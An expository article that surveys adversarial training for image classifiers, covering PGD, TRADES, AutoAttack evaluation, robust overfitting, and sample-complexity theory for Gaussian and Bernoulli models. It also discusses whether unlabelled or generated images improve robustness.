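# Do generated and pseudo-labelled images improve adversarial robustness, and does sample-complexity theory explain it?

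## Adversarial training and its failure on new images

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "horse". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and make few mistakes on ordinary photographs. But an attacker who knows the network can alter a photograph, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, gives the example of a stop sign that a classifier labels as a speed-limit sign after such a change.

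The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on altered images instead of the originals. It works well on the training images but much less well on new ones. Since 2019 researchers have narrowed the gap by adding images to the training set, at first real photographs with machine-made labels and later pictures from an image generator. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, the leading method on one standard test uses 300 million generated pictures. The added images clearly help, but the reason is still in doubt.

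### Attack and defence as one problem

The perturbation limit ε is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value in the image, while the ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes and the field's usual benchmark, the customary limit is 8/255 under ℓ∞. Each pixel is stored as a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8.

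Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define robust error as the probability that a fresh image x with true label y has at least one misclassified neighbour within the limit:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,\exists\, x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\ f(x')\neq y\,\big]$$

Robust accuracy is one minus this probability. The attacker can leave the image unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right.

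Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here δ is the perturbation, θ is the network's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For the inner maximum, the attacker finds the perturbation of each image that gives the highest loss. For the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep this highest loss low on average. The average is over 𝒟, the whole population of images, but a trainer has only a finite sample from it. Most of the dispute over extra data is about this difference between the sample and the population.

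For a network of useful size nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so trainers approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. Each step moves every value by α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π then returns any value beyond the limit to the limit. Suppose the limit is 8/255, the step size is 2/255 and a pixel value starts at 100. If the gradient stays positive, four steps raise the value to 108. A fifth would raise it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. After perhaps ten such steps, the trainer uses the resulting image for training and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it.

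These steps are not guaranteed to end at the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attackers will rarely do much better.

Many later experiments use a variant called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, observed that robust error is exactly the sum of ordinary error and "boundary error", the chance that a correctly classified image lies within ε of the line where the network changes its answer. Their loss has a term for each part:

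$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The accuracy term rewards the right answer on the unaltered image. The stability term penalises any difference between the network's outputs on that image and on the perturbed one. The version in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) measures this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight β sets how much the stability term counts relative to the accuracy term. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 for a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. They also noted that the stability term does not contain the label y, so unlabelled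 images can contribute to it.

### How researchers measure robustness

Accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed. A weak or badly tuned attack therefore overstates a network's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximise. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

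Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences that use no randomness. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. In recent papers, robust accuracy normally means accuracy under AutoAttack. Figures from before 2020 come from other attacks and tend to be at least a few points too high.

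RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It limits ℓ∞ perturbations to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the larger photographs of ImageNet. It excludes designs that merely obstruct gradient-based attacks, such as networks that behave randomly, and marks entries that used extra data. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255. The best had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. The best classifier without a defence had 99.5% clean accuracy, so robustness still lowers accuracy on ordinary images by about six points.

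Four other datasets recur in this literature. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 and also has 50,000 training images, but divides them into 100 classes of 500 each. SVHN contains house-number digits cut from street photographs. Schmidt and colleagues chose it because it has more than 600,000 training images. ImageNet, in the version that *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) and most other studies use, has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller images.

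Most of the networks are Wide ResNets, convolutional networks whose names give their depth and width. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as a basic residual network, and WRN-70-16 has 70 layers and is sixteen times as wide. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) call these the two most common architectures on RobustBench in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, here 16 pixels square, and relates every patch to every other. The adversarially trained ViT-B/16 in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) correctly classifies 74.7% of unaltered ImageNet pictures and about half of them under attack at 4/255.

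### The gap between training images and new ones

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the min-max objective. The network fitted the training set fully, even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% under a PGD attack. The 47% was the best published figure at the time.

The robust generalisation gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on held-out images. Here it was about 50 points, whereas the same network's accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about 13 points between training and test. The network clearly had the capacity to resist attacks on its 50,000 training images, and PGD was good enough to train it to do so, but much of that resistance did not carry over to new images. The size of the gap varies by dataset. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in near black and white, the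 same method gave about 90% robust accuracy on test images, with little gap.

Schmidt and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 result as a sign that the dataset may be too small. The dataset could also be large enough but poorly used by the training procedure, and two years later Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found evidence for this explanation in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust error on test images throughout. The error was lowest, at 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments), around the 100th pass through the data. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on training images kept falling.

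Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. It rarely happens in ordinary training, where networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse, long after they have fitted the training set. With adversarial training, they found it on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset (ℓ∞ limit) | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (8/255) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
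| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Early stopping was the remedy that worked best. It keeps the network from the point in training where its robust error on held-out images was lowest, and a validation set of 1,000 images was enough to find that point. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, whose published result also came from an early checkpoint.

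The 51.4% robust error on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to a robust accuracy of 48.6%, close to the 47% that Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2018. Stopping training early raises it to 56.8%, so eight points of the shortfall were unrelated to the number of images. Even with early stopping, however, more than 40% of test images remained vulnerable, and the usual remedies for overfitting hardly changed that figure. On a smaller network, where early stopping gave 46.7% robust error, penalising large weights and blending training images lowered the error at the best checkpoint by less than half a point. Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs, with labels from an ordinary classifier, lowered it to 40.2%.

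### What it means to need more data

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. An upper bound shows that some method reaches that error with a certain number of examples, though a better method might need fewer. A lower bound shows that no method can reach it with fewer than a certain number. Proving that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning therefore requires a lower bound for the robust task that is higher than an upper bound for the ordinary one. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for an idealised two-class problem, in which the extra examples needed for robustness grow roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

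Bounds of either kind hold only for the distribution and type of example they are stated for. A lower bound on the number of labelled examples leaves open whether unlabelled ones could replace some of them, and a theorem about idealised clusters of points does not by itself establish how many more photographs CIFAR-10 needs.

The extra images in the experiments differ in where the pictures and their labels come from. Labelled real images are photographs that people have sorted by hand, which is slow and expensive. Pseudo-labelled real images are photographs labelled by a trained classifier. They are cheap, but some of the labels are wrong and some of the photographs may fit none of the classes. Generated images come from a generative model. If the model produces pictures of a requested class, that class is the label; otherwise a classifier supplies it. In one CIFAR-10 set-up, Wang and colleagues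 mixed 15,000 original images with 35,000 generated ones in each pass through the data. Recipes of this type now lead the field, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) builds on one for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Whether generated images count as extra data depends partly on convention. An early version of the RobustBench ranking listed a network trained on a million synthetic images as using no extra data, presumably because the generator had learned from CIFAR-10 alone. A generator trained on other photographs does introduce external data, meaning information from outside the benchmark's training set. For example, Wang and colleagues obtained their best TinyImageNet result with a generator trained on all of ImageNet.

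The generators are mostly diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to real images, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and the network learns to estimate the original image. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A fixed, pretrained network converts each real and generated image into a list of numbers. The mean and covariance of these lists summarise each collection, and FID is the distance between the two summaries, so a lower FID means the collections are more alike by this measure. On CIFAR-10, DDPM, an influential model from 2020, has an FID of 3.17, and its 2022 successor EDM has 1.97, although Wang and colleagues could not tell their pictures apart by eye. Because FID describes a whole collection, a low value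 does not ensure that any one picture matches its label.

These results have produced several explanations of the gain. The simplest is that 50,000 images are enough for a network to learn to classify ordinary images but too few for it to learn to classify them under attack. Some researchers add that unlabelled images can make up the shortage, because much of what the network has to learn is to keep its predictions stable under attack, and the exact label matters little for that. Others extend the argument to generated images, arguing that a good enough generator can stand in for the population of photographs. Those who disagree argue that the gain does not come from the amount of data. A generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set adds no new photographs, so if its images still raise robust accuracy, the cause may lie in how training uses the original 50,000 images, perhaps because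 the generated ones limit robust overfitting.

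## The view that robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues argued that part of the 50-point gap on CIFAR-10 arises because robust learning needs more examples, so a better method than adversarial training might not close it entirely. They proved that for some kinds of data, a learner can reach high ordinary accuracy from a single example but needs many more for robust accuracy, whatever method it uses. The proof concerns an artificial problem simple enough to work through by hand, so they then looked for the same pattern in real images.

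### The Gaussian model

In the artificial problem an example x is a list of d numbers, standing in for pixel values, and its label y is +1 or −1. To generate an example, toss a fair coin for the label, take a fixed vector θ for +1 or its opposite −θ for −1, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The two classes are therefore round clouds of points centred on θ and −θ. The learner does not know θ and must estimate it from n labelled examples. Schmidt and colleagues set the length of θ to √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size, and let σ be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). When d is a million, d^(1/4) is about 32, so the noise in a coordinate can be many times larger than the signal.

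One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. Multiplying it by its label gives w = yx, a very noisy copy of θ. The classifier labels each new example x with the sign of the score ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products of w and x. With high probability, it errs on at most 1% of new examples. The signal adds about 1 per coordinate to the score, always in the right direction, for a total of about d. The noise adds terms of size σ² with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of about σ²√d. If σ is a constant times d^(1/4), the noise total is a fixed fraction of d, which is well below the signal when the constant is small enough.

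### How small errors add up under attack

An ℓ∞ attacker may move every coordinate by ε. Against a linear classifier the best attack is simple: move each coordinate in whichever direction lowers the score of the correct class. The score then falls by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

The attacker can exploit an error of either sign in any coordinate of w. Errors that mostly cancelled on ordinary examples therefore add up across all d coordinates in this sum, so the learner has to estimate θ far more precisely.

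It can do so by averaging. Let ŵ be the mean of yx over n examples, which reduces the noise in each coordinate from σ to σ/√n. While noise still dominates ŵ, the attack costs the score about εσ/√n per coordinate. The signal contributes about 1, so the classifier withstands the attack once n exceeds roughly ε²σ². Since σ² can be of order √d, this becomes ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, the averaged classifier has at most 1% robust error with high probability once

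$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where c is a constant. Against a weaker attacker, with ε below ¼d^(−1/4), one example is still enough.

If d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.25, then ε²√d is 0.0625 × 1,000 = 62.5 examples, compared with one for ordinary accuracy. The theorem gives these numbers only up to constants, but the actual errors are easy to calculate in a particular case. If every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1 and σ is 20, the signal contributes 1,000,000 to the score of a new example, however many examples the learner has averaged.

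| Examples averaged | Amount the attack takes off the score | Random spread of the score (one standard deviation) | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,990,000 | 400,000 | 0.6% | almost 100% |
| 16 | 1,017,000 | 102,000 | almost 0 | 57% |
| 26 | 808,000 | 81,000 | almost 0 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 448,000 | 45,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With 16 examples, the classifier almost never errs on ordinary data, but its error rate under attack is above 50%. Ten more examples bring the error rate under attack below 1%.

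### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Averaging could simply be a wasteful way to learn, so Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Draw θ at random, each coordinate from a standard Gaussian, and set σ to a constant times d^(1/4). Then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) whenever

$$n \le c'\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

with c′ another constant. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 has a robust error of ½, so with this few examples the data are practically worthless against the attacker. The bound assumes no limit on computing power, and it covers any procedure that starts from the n examples, including one that first fits an image generator to them.

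The proof works by finding an attack that erases all the information in the label. After n examples, the rules of Gaussian inference give the learner a best guess at θ, namely

$$m=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z,\qquad \bar z=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_ix_i$$

Given what the learner knows, a new positive example comes from a Gaussian around m, and a new negative example from a Gaussian of the same shape around −m. If the attacker subtracts m from every positive example and adds m to every negative one, both classes follow the same Gaussian around the origin. An altered example then reveals nothing about its label, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

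The attacker may do this only if no coordinate of m exceeds ε in size. A typical coordinate of m has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times as big. The attack therefore stays within the limit while n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d). When σ² is of order √d, this matches the theorem's bound up to a constant.

The attacker needs only one perturbation for each class and can compute it from the training data without looking at the classifier, so the same perturbations defeat every algorithm trained on those data. The same lower bound holds without anyone tampering with individual examples if the class means move by up to ε between training and use.

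The theorem is much more informative about how the required number of examples grows with d than about its value at any given d. The proofs show that 64ε²√d examples suffice, which is 4,000 in the worked case, but this assumes noise of about σ = 1 instead of 20. They also show that learning must fail with fewer than ε²σ²/(8 log d) examples. With σ = 20 this is about 0.2, which is less than one example, so the bound rules out nothing. The sharper inequality behind it gives a lower bound on robust error of 29% after one example and almost zero after two. The proved gap is therefore small at a million dimensions, although the averaged classifier does need about 26 examples. The gap becomes large only as d grows further.

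Schmidt and colleagues also gave two reasons why the bound might not apply to real images. Real images may have much less noise, relative to the signal, than the model assumes. Or an algorithm with some built-in knowledge of images might succeed for the particular θ that describes real images, while failing for most others. Convolutional networks already have a little of this knowledge built in. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that adding more could make classifiers more robust, although networks usually learn such things from data.

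### Binary data, where the gap disappears

MNIST does not seem to fit this account, because its robust generalisation gap is small. To explain this, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second artificial problem, the Bernoulli model. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so in this model every coordinate of θ and of x is either +1 or −1. Each coordinate of x matches the corresponding coordinate of yθ with probability ½ + τ.

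Ordinary learning is as easy here as in the Gaussian model. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), a single example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error. When d is a million, τ = 0.039 is enough, even though a coordinate then agrees with its class only 53.9% of the time.

For linear classifiers robustness is again expensive. For any γ between 0 and ½, and for ε below 3τ, a linear classifier has an expected robust error of at least ½ − γ if

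$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2 d}{\log(d/\gamma)}$$

This bound contains d where the Gaussian bound contains √d, but the two requirements are similar because ε is of order d^(−1/4) here, which makes ε²d of order √d. When ε exceeds 3τ, more data cannot make a linear classifier robust, because its robust error is at least one sixth even if the learner knows θ exactly.

The difficulty disappears if each coordinate is replaced, before classification, by +1 if it is zero or more and by −1 if it is negative. An unaltered coordinate is +1 or −1, so an attacker who can move it by less than 1 cannot change its sign, and thresholding restores the original example. Robust error then equals ordinary error. The classifier learned from one example therefore has at most 1% robust error for every ε below 1, whereas linear classifiers fail beyond about ε = 0.12 when d is a million and τ = 0.039.

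The two models need about the same number of examples for ordinary learning, but differ by a factor of order √d for robust learning. In the Bernoulli model, robust learning needs the extra examples only because the classifier is restricted to be linear, whereas in the Gaussian model no other type of classifier would reduce the number needed. Whether robustness needs more data therefore depends on both the distribution and the type of classifier, and cannot be inferred from how easy the ordinary task is. Xiong and colleagues, who reviewed 77 papers on data and robustness, noted that most of the formal results assume simple distributions like these, which do not describe real datasets realistically.

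The Bernoulli result did lead to a successful prediction. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer that has two outputs for each pixel x, max(0, x − ε) and max(0, 1 − x − ε), where black is 0 and white is 1. An intermediate grey gives small values in both, while a nearly white or nearly black pixel gives a large value in just one. Networks with this layer reached good robust accuracy from far fewer training digits. Even without adversarial training, they came close to the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the fixed layer only removed the need to learn them. On CIFAR-10, whose colours are not close to binary, thresholding made no significant difference.

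### Training on fewer images

If robust learning needs more examples, ordinary accuracy should level off early as the training set grows, while robust accuracy keeps rising. Schmidt and colleagues tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained networks on random subsets of each dataset, with the classes in equal proportion. Each larger subset contained all the smaller ones. They measured accuracy on test images at several perturbation limits.

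| Dataset | Perturbation limits at test time | PGD steps in training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 (pixel values from 0 to 1) | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0, 2, 4 and 8 (pixel values from 0 to 255) | 10 |
| SVHN | 0, 1, 2 and 4 (pixel values from 0 to 255) | 10 |

The test attack was always PGD with 20 steps. For each subset size and test limit, they trained networks with several training limits and, for SVHN, more than one network size, and kept the best accuracy. They wanted to measure what a dataset of that size makes possible rather than how well one particular network does. At almost every test limit, the networks trained against the strongest attacker were the most robust.

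On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took substantially more images under attack than without one. SVHN gives the clearest evidence because it is by far the largest of the three. Ordinary accuracy on SVHN levelled off well before robust accuracy reached its maximum, as the theory predicts. CIFAR-10 has too few images to show where either accuracy would level off.

The training procedure can matter as well as the number of images. On MNIST, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that the outcome of adversarial training depended greatly on how the network's weights were initialized, while ordinary training was insensitive to this choice.

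This sensitivity matters for the subsampling experiments because their curves show how many images one training procedure needs, whereas a lower bound applies to every possible procedure. Schmidt and colleagues ran the experiments two years before Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting, so part of the apparent shortage of images may come from training for too long. The robust accuracies are probably also a little too high, since they were measured before AutoAttack existed. Neither problem would easily explain why robust accuracy on SVHN was still rising after ordinary accuracy had stopped. The experiments are good evidence that adversarial training, as practised in 2018, needed more images than ordinary training, but they cannot show that this need is unavoidable.

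### Sharper results for simple distributions

Later work has measured more exactly how many extra examples robust learning needs, and the number varies a great deal even among simple distributions. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, kept the two Gaussian clouds but allowed them any shape and almost any distance apart, and allowed the attacker's limit to be measured in any norm.

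Their analysis starts from the best robust classifier. Let z be the perturbation within the limit that brings the mean θ closest to the origin. For round clouds and an ℓ∞ limit, θ − z is θ with each coordinate moved towards zero by ε, or set to zero if its magnitude is below ε. The best robust classifier for means θ and −θ is the best ordinary classifier for the closer pair θ − z and −(θ − z). When the noise has σ = 1, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio is the distance between this closer pair, r = 2‖θ − z‖, and the lowest achievable robust error is the chance that a standard Gaussian exceeds r/2.

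Dan and colleagues illustrate this with two problems that are equally easy without an attacker. In both, the mean θ has length 6 and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 6/√d. If every coordinate of θ is 6/√d, the attacker can cancel θ entirely, and no classifier does better than chance. If θ has 6 in one coordinate and zero elsewhere, the attacker can barely affect it when d is large, and the best robust error is far below one in a million. More examples can't help in the first problem, so a fair comparison has to use excess error, which is the robust error minus the lowest achievable robust error.

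For this excess, Dan and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that match up to lower-order factors:

$$\text{excess robust error}\;\approx\; e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac{d}{n}$$

Ordinary learning follows the same formula, with r equal to the distance between the original means. An attack therefore increases the multiplier but doesn't change the dependence on d and n. For round clouds and an ℓ2 limit, the multiplier grows by a factor of exp(ε‖θ‖ − ε²/2). With means of length 6, reaching the same excess error takes about 1.8 times as many examples at ε = 0.1 and about 245 times as many at ε = 1. The factor can be exponential in d when the means are far apart and the attacker is strong.

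They also found that the averaged classifier can remain suboptimal however much data it has. As n grows, it approaches the best ordinary classifier, which gives weight to coordinates with small means that an attacker can cancel. Suppose ε is 0.1 and there are 50 coordinates, the first with mean 1.1 and the rest with mean 0.1. With unlimited data, the averaged classifier has a robust error of about 20%, while a classifier that uses only the first coordinate has 16%. In simulations of this type with up to 12,800 examples, the averaged classifier's excess error levelled off above zero, while the excess error of an estimator built on θ − z kept falling. The averaged classifier is nearly optimal under Schmidt and colleagues' assumptions, but in general a learner needs the right objective as well as enough examples.

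Gaussian clouds overlap, so even the best classifier makes some errors, and an attack raises this minimum. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, objected that the gaps between standard and robust learning in earlier work depend on this increase. They argued that many real tasks have well-separated classes, for which some classifier makes no errors even under attack. For linear classifiers, they found that whether robust learning still needs more examples in that case depends on how far apart the classes are.

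Suppose the classes are only just far enough apart for a linear classifier to resist every perturbation up to ε. For any algorithm that learns a linear classifier from n examples, there is such a distribution on which its expected robust error is at least of order d/n, where d is the dimension of the data. On the same distribution, an algorithm that places the boundary as far as possible from both classes has an ordinary error of order 1/n, independent of d. Many boundaries give perfect ordinary accuracy, but only one is perfectly robust. Finding it requires examples close to the edges of the classes, and the number required grows with d.

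With some room to spare, the dependence on d disappears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed a simple form of adversarial training based on the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms. For each example the learner finds the worst perturbation within the limit and, if the current classifier gets the result wrong, adds the perturbed example, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The expected robust error is then at most of order

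$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{D}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

where γ is the distance left between the boundary and the nearest perturbed example, and D is the diameter of the set of all perturbed examples. If γ is a fair fraction of D, robust learning needs only a constant factor more data than ordinary learning. As γ shrinks towards zero, this guarantee becomes useless, and the cost of order d returns in the worst case. The result weakens any general claim that robustness is expensive in high dimensions. It does not settle the matter for photographs, because no linear function of the pixels separates the classes of CIFAR-10.

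Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the assumption of a linear boundary. They assumed instead that the probability of a label changes smoothly with the input, and allowed an attacker to move the input by up to ε in ℓ2 distance. If the smoothness is the same in every direction, the best achievable robust error, above the lowest possible ordinary error, is in the worst case of order

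$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}}+\psi(\varepsilon)$$

Here β measures the smoothness, and a larger α means that fewer inputs have nearly even odds of either label. The term with n is the classical rate for ordinary classification. The attack adds only ψ(ε), which does not depend on n and remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. For example, with β = 1, α = 1 and d = 2, the sum is of order 1/√n + ε. If ε = 0.01 and we ignore constants, the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples, and beyond that more data soon makes little difference.

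In this setting, then, an attack sets a minimum robust error that no number of examples can get below, but it does not slow learning down. The worst case over all smooth distributions may be a poor guide to photographs, just as Gaussian clouds may be. Still, the result means that low robust accuracy alone is not evidence of too little data. The evidence for a shortage on CIFAR-10 is that robust accuracy is much lower on test images than on training images, and that it rises as the training set grows.

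## The view that unlabelled images can fill the shortage

CIFAR-10 may have too few examples for robust learning, and labelling more photographs is expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues argued in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the additional examples do not need labels. A robust classifier must give the same answer for an image and for every small alteration of it, and a trainer can check this without knowing the correct answer. Labels are still needed to learn which class is which, but CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images are enough for that, since an ordinary classifier trained on them is about 96% accurate. Three other groups made similar arguments at about the same time.

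### Accuracy and stability

TRADES rests on a split of robust error into ordinary error and boundary error. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, bounded robust error by a similar sum, whose first term counts every image on which an attack can change the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right:

$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\underbrace{\Pr_{x}\big[\,\exists\,x':\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\ f(x')\ne f(x)\,\big]}_{\text{instability}}\;+\;\text{ordinary error}$$

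Like the stability term in TRADES, the instability term contains no label, so a trainer can reduce it with unlabelled images. Zhai and colleagues replaced the ordinary error with a textbook bound, which is the sum of the error on n labelled training images, a measure of the classifier's flexibility, and a remainder that shrinks like 1/√n. This bound does not involve the attack, so controlling the ordinary error requires no more labels than ordinary learning does.

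On CIFAR-10, most of the robust error comes from instability. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, cited the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 87% accuracy on clean images and 46% under attack. Ordinary mistakes account for 13 percentage points of its 54% robust error, and instability accounts for the other 41.

The inequality does not show how many unlabelled images are enough. The instability term is an average over the whole population of images, and a network can be stable around its training images but not around new ones. Stability is also useless without accuracy, since a classifier that labels every image "truck" is perfectly stable.

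### Self-training in the Gaussian model

Carmon and colleagues calculated how many unlabelled examples are enough in the Gaussian model, where the two classes are round clouds centred on θ and −θ. They kept the length of θ at √d but set the noise variance to σ² = √(n₀d), so that n₀ labelled examples are just enough to train a useful ordinary classifier. If n₀ = 100 and d = 10⁸, σ is about 316, while a typical coordinate of θ is about 1.

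The learner first averages yx over the n₀ labelled examples. This gives an intermediate classifier, which has an expected ordinary error of at most one third when d/n₀ is large. The learner then uses it to assign a pseudo-label ỹ to each of ñ unlabelled examples, and averages ỹx over those examples to get the final classifier w. Since each example is x = yθ + σg, with g standard Gaussian noise, the average splits into a signal and a noise term:

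$$w=\gamma\,\theta+\frac{\sigma}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i\,g_i,\qquad \gamma=\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i\,y_i$$

Here γ is the share of pseudo-labels that are right minus the share that are wrong. If two thirds are right, γ is one third, and the signal is a third of the size it would be with correct labels. The signal stays that size as ñ grows, while the noise in each coordinate falls like 1/√ñ, so with enough unlabelled examples w points almost exactly along θ. The length of w doesn't matter, because the classifier uses only the sign of ⟨w, x⟩.

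Each pseudo-label depends partly on the noise in its own example, so the noise terms might not cancel. This dependence is limited to one direction, because the intermediate classifier uses only the example's component along that direction. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label and averages out as usual. Carmon and colleagues bounded the contribution of the remaining direction separately.

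Their Theorem 2 states that, when d/n₀ is large enough, the final classifier has an expected robust error of at most 0.1% once

$$\tilde n\;\ge\;288\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

If every example is labelled, the same guarantee holds with 4 in place of 288. For n₀ = 100, d = 10⁸ and ε = 0.25, √(d/n₀) is 1,000 and ε² is 0.0625, so the guarantee requires 25,000 examples if all are labelled, or 100 labelled and 1.8 million unlabelled examples if not.

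Most of the 72-fold difference comes from cautious bounds in the proof. To allow for bad luck, the proof assumes only that γ is at least 1/6. A signal six times weaker requires 36 times as many examples, and a loose bound on the noise doubles that. If every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, the errors can be calculated directly. The intermediate classifier is then wrong on about 16% of ordinary examples, so γ is about 0.68 and far fewer unlabelled examples are enough.

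| Training data | Number that the theorems guarantee is enough | Number needed by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 25,000 | about 9,700 |
| 100 labelled examples, plus unlabelled ones | 1,800,000 | about 21,000 |

By this calculation, a pseudo-labelled example is worth nearly half a labelled one. A classifier trained on the 100 labelled examples alone fails under attack almost every time.

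This result is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on the number of examples any algorithm needs for robust learning, because self-training uses at least as many examples as supervised learning and only reduces how many need labels. In this model, robust learning needs more inputs than ordinary learning but no more labels. However, the lower bound is weak at these sizes. It rules out robust learning only with fewer than about 42 labelled examples, and it exceeds the 100 available only when d is above roughly 700 million.

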